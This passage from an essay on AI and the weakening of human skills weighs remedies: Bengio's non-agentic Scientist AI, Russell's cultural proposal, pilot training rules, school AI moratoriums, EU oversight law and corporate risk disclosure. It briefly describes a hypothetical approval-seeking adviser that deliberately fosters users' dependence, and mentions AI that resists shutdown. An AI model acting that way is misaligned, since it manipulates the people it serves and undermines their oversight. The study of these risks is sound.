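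This design would reduce the danger of people losing control of AI because the system is meant to have no goals for what happens after it answers. It would have no reason to gather resources, resist being switched off or slant an answer to get a particular result. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action they propose would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Someone could still turn it into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and connecting its answers to software that carries them out.

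Scientist AI would also leave people more to do. Someone who asks how to mend a leaking pipe still has to mend it, and will probably be better at it next time. The benefit is smaller in office work, where finding the answer is often the job itself. A lawyer who asks whether a contract is valid and copies out the reply gets very little practice at legal work.

A system that only gives advice can still end up making most of the decisions. In a numerical example from Oberman, who is affiliated with LawZero, each message that encourages reliance moves the person 1% of the remaining way to complete reliance. If nothing interrupts it, an adviser whose goal is approval does best by sending about 64 such messages. By then the person follows its advice nearly half the time, and the adviser can stop encouraging reliance and just be helpful.

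Scientist AI wouldn't seek approval, so it should have no such plan. But people could come to depend on it simply because it was right. Its stated uncertainty might make them more careful, though nobody has shown that it would. Earlier experiments are not reassuring, since people with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when a wrong answer cost them money.

Oberman considers two safeguards that would apply to any adviser. The first is a fixed limit on how far people follow it. For example, a court might require judges to decide one case in five without the adviser, which would also give them practice. The second is to wipe the adviser's memory regularly, which removes its reward for building up reliance if the sessions are short enough. The proof of this assumes that the person's reliance also returns to zero, but people keep their habits after a chatbot's memory is wiped.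 Both safeguards make the adviser less useful, and Oberman acknowledges that neither stops people's unaided abilities from declining through disuse.

Scientist AI also has to compete with the agents companies already sell, which book trips, write programs and send emails. A customer who wants a task finished has little reason to buy a system that only explains how to do it. Bengio's proposal might still succeed in laboratories and regulatory agencies, where the people in charge want explanations they can check, but those people are the least likely to want a machine that does everything.

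## Cultural and legal proposals

Designing AI to keep people capable won't work if they are free to replace it with AI that doesn't. In *Human Compatible*, Russell concludes that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical." He calls for a movement that would lead people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, and likens it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He accepts that this would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale" and radical changes in how society works, and thinks people might need help from superintelligent machines to achieve it.

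The book covers this remedy in only a few sentences. Airlines, schools and legislators have adopted much smaller measures, some for other reasons.

### Sparta and the Amish

Sparta is an odd model for self-reliance. Its male citizens trained for war from childhood and relied on others for almost everything else. Enslaved people called helots grew their food, and citizens did not practise trades. Sparta does suggest that people who don't have to work for a living can keep up a demanding discipline for generations. But the Spartans had a practical reason to train, because the helots greatly outnumbered them and sometimes revolted. Russell's movement would have to keep people learning without any such threat.

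The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are a closer precedent, and they show that a culture can turn down useful machines and survive beside one that accepts them. Each Amish community decides which technologies to allow, partly by asking whether a device would make its members less reliant on one another. Most Amish children choose to join the church as adults, and the Amish population has more than doubled since 2000, to about 400,000.

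Large families explain much of that growth, though, and the Amish depend on outsiders for hospitals and defence. Their way of life preserves farming and carpentry, but most Amish leave school at about 14, and it wouldn't produce people who could supervise a power grid. A country that tried something similar would face competition from countries that automated faster, and it would have no outsiders to protect it.

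### Whether the remedy is illiberal

Suppose a woman has thought carefully about her life and wants machines to look after her. Russell's movement would try to change what she wants, which looks like the kind of interference that liberals object to.

Russell's book strengthens this objection. He discusses the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person. He is wary of "nudges", which change how people encounter a choice to steer them towards, say, saving for retirement, because each nudge assumes a particular idea of a better life. He is more comfortable with what he calls preference-neutral processes, such as travelling widely or exploring many moral traditions, which people undertake without expecting their preferences to change in any particular direction. A movement for autonomy and ability aims to change preferences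 in a particular direction, so it is not preference-neutral.

A defender of efforts to promote self-reliance can reply that nobody's preferences are free of influence. Russell points out that families, employers, governments and the media constantly shape them, and that machines can't avoid doing so either. Companies that sell AI already spend a great deal on making reliance attractive, so if nobody argued for self-reliance, most of the influence would favour reliance. This reply is a good defence of using advertising and public argument to promote self-reliance, but it does little to justify compulsion.

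Russell also distinguishes changing a preference from discovering it, which gives the movement a better defence. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can find out whether she likes it by trying some. Similarly, the movement could let people try repairing a bicycle or arguing a case unaided, and then accept their verdict. Hardly anyone could call that illiberal, but some people would still prefer the machine afterwards.

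The case for compulsion is much stronger in schools than anywhere else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices before the child is old enough to make them. Liberal societies already make children go to school, partly for this reason.

### Whether machines should help

Russell suggests that superintelligent machines could help design the cultural change and find the right balance between help and self-reliance for each person. People would then be relying on machines to become less reliant on them. They would also be letting machines shape their preferences, and Russell warns that a machine built to satisfy preferences has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

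The best reply compares AI to a physiotherapist, whose patients depend on her for a few months so that they can walk without her. The comparison holds if the help tapers off, which people could check. For example, a town might use AI to plan a programme of practical lessons, then run the lessons without AI for several years to see whether they lasted. The reply is a weaker defence of using AI to find the right balance for each individual, because that job never ends.

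If the movement needs machines at all, it would be safer to use them early, while people still know how to plan a curriculum themselves and can judge a machine's plan rather than take it on trust.

### Pilots who practise flying by hand

Aviation has the clearest example of rules that make people practise what a machine normally does. Airliners fly on autopilot for most of nearly every flight. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died.

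In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it had found an increase in manual flying errors. The advice wasn't binding, but the agency issued a binding rule that November. Since 2019 the rule has required airline pilots to train in skills including manual departures and arrivals, slow flight and recovery from a stall.

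There is reasonable evidence that practice preserves the skill of flying by hand. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a simulated approach by hand. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than the time since flight school. The study didn't assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

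In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. But the pilots struggled to keep track of their position without the map display, work out what to do next and recognise that an instrument had failed. Those who said their minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample was small, but it suggests that a few hours of handling the controls may not preserve the judgement needed in an emergency.

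Competition between airlines doesn't undermine these rules, because they apply to every airline in the market and cost little. They also have an obvious purpose, since the pilot is the backup when the automation fails. If aircraft became better than pilots at handling failures, an airline without pilots would be cheaper and safer. Anyone who still wanted people to practise would have to argue that knowing how to fly is valuable in itself, and passengers might not pay extra for that.

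### Keeping generative AI away from pupils

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 14). The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", a concern close to Russell's. Up to 50,000 high school students may join supervised pilots. In one pilot, students spend up to 20 minutes a week on a maths program that prompts them to explain their reasoning.

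The Los Angeles moratorium covers every grade, but only on devices the district provides. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026) reports that senior administrators imposed it on their own authority and that school board members learned of it at a committee meeting.

It is too early to know how either policy affects learning. A panel of parents, teachers, students and experts will make recommendations to New York's schools in April 2027. The city is still developing what *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. The moratorium will be harder to assess because it applies to all the younger pupils at once, leaving no similar group in the city for comparison. The Stanford review found very few studies of AI in schools that could establish cause and effect, and the moratorium may not add another. New York could have learned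 a good deal more by starting with half its schools, chosen at random.

Pupils can also get around the limits, for example by having a chatbot do their homework. Google now puts an AI summary above its search results by default, and Alyson Klein reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that Los Angeles simply told students not to interact with it. A board member acknowledged that the policy has gaps when students use AI away from district devices, according to La Opinión's *LAUSD prohíbe uso de inteligencia artificial en las aulas* (2026). Sequeira, in *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*, cites a survey in which 86% of students had used AI for school or personal reasons in the 2024–25 school year.

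Some students want stricter rules. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) describes New York students complaining, a month into the term, that staff were still using AI for slideshows, quizzes and posters. One 17-year-old wanted AI "nowhere near our education". This student belongs to a campaign group and may not be typical, but a restriction is less illiberal if the people subject to it ask for it.

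Both districts had restricted AI before, when they blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York's chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT by May and that Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts back down again, because parents and teachers have since built a movement for limits on AI.

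Whether the limits last will depend a good deal on how universities and employers judge young people. If they test applicants without AI, children who practised unaided will have an advantage, and other districts will have a reason to copy New York. But if they judge coursework that applicants could have produced with AI, those children will look slow. Governments can influence this. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several of the country's leading AI companies switched off the feature that answers questions from photographs, though only for a few days. Because they acted together, each had less reason to fear losing users to its rivals.

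### Being present and being able to judge

Other laws try to keep adults involved in decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to their tendency to trust the system too much. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

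Nobody yet knows how well this will work. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of large companies, notes that the EU has deferred the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

The EU's data protection law shows why Article 26 mentions competence and authority. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. A bank could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever its software recommended. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a German agency's credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though an employee formally decides.

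Requiring human oversight can even do harm. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that their presence makes faulty systems seem safe. Earlier experiments, in which people followed most of a sabotaged chatbot's wrong answers, support his first conclusion. In a submission quoted by Saeri and colleagues, the software company Palantir warned that people supervising self-driving vehicles can make an emergency worse, because after a long time with nothing to do they aren't ready to intervene.

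Regulators could test whether the people who oversee AI systems can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. A bank could plant 100 wrong recommendations among a loan officer's cases each year and remove them before they affected anyone. An officer who caught 60 of them and seldom overruled sound advice would be exercising judgement, but one who caught only five would not. The AI Act doesn't require a test of this kind.

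New York's schools bar AI from grading and from decisions about placement, promotion and graduation. Teachers who mark every essay get constant practice at judging essays. If they approved a machine's marks instead, they might slowly lose the ability to tell when those marks are wrong. But marking takes a lot of time.

The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so competitors in that market face the same rules. They can still compete by providing less oversight. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case costs a sixtieth as much per case as one who spends ten minutes, though a person reviews every case either way. The Act exempts military systems, where a slow human decision could do the most harm and the pressure to remove people is probably greatest.

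### Monitoring people's abilities

All these measures would be easier to defend with clear evidence that human abilities are declining. The metrics of human ability that Critch and Krueger proposed in *ARCHES* could provide that evidence.

Good surveys already cover literacy and numeracy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022–23 for its Survey of Adult Skills, and its PISA tests cover 15-year-olds. Norway has long tested the reasoning of nearly all its young men for military service. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used those records to show that scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same pattern appeared among brothers, so a change in which families were having children couldn't explain it.

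Attention is harder to monitor. Many claims that it is shrinking come from studies of how long people look at one screen before switching, which measure behavior rather than ability. Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues combined results from a standard concentration test taken between 1990 and 2021 and found that adults had moderately improved. There is no comparable international record for interpersonal skills.

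More frequent surveys would also detect a decline sooner. Suppose adults' numeracy fell by one point a year, and a survey could reliably detect a fall of four points. A yearly survey would reveal the decline after about four years. The OECD tests adults only about once a decade, so its survey could reveal the decline six years later than a yearly one.

It would also be hard to tell from a survey whether AI had caused a decline in skills. Adult literacy had already stagnated or fallen in most of the countries the OECD tested in 2022–23, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Researchers could learn more by testing the same people repeatedly and recording how they use AI. People would have to take part of each test without AI, so that it measured their own ability. General tests would not cover specialised knowledge, so regulators would need separate drills for the engineers and doctors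 whose skills everyone else relies on.

Competition would threaten monitoring less than the other measures, because monitoring costs little and slows nobody down. But governments might ignore the results. They tend to worry about their country's position in international rankings, which would not change if every country's scores fell together.

### What large companies acknowledge

Much of the reliance on AI that could weaken people happens inside companies, which rarely mention the risk. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents, most of them collected in early 2026, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and checked which of the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository each company acknowledged. Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency, the category that includes enfeeblement, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. An estimated 0.4% of the top 1,000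 acknowledge loss of human agency, though the data are compatible with a figure as high as 3%.

Even 4% may be too high. IBM wrote that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently, which is close to Russell's worry, but Salesforce's statement was about software that might send emails a sales manager hadn't approved. By contrast, the experts in the earlier Delphi survey gave companies that use AI an average of 4.2 out of 5 for their responsibility to address this risk.

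The study measures what companies say in public, and some may be doing more than they disclose. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers chose the sample. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported acting on AI risks, but they seldom said which risk the action was meant to reduce. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company has done anything to keep its staff capable.

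Saeri and colleagues want standard reporting on AI risks and cite climate reporting as a precedent. When Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. A company that volunteers bad news may only invite criticism, but that matters less if its competitors have to report too. Emissions are easier to report than human agency because they can be measured in tonnes. To report on agency, a bank would need figures such as how many planted errors its loan officers caught, or how well they judged borrowers without the software.
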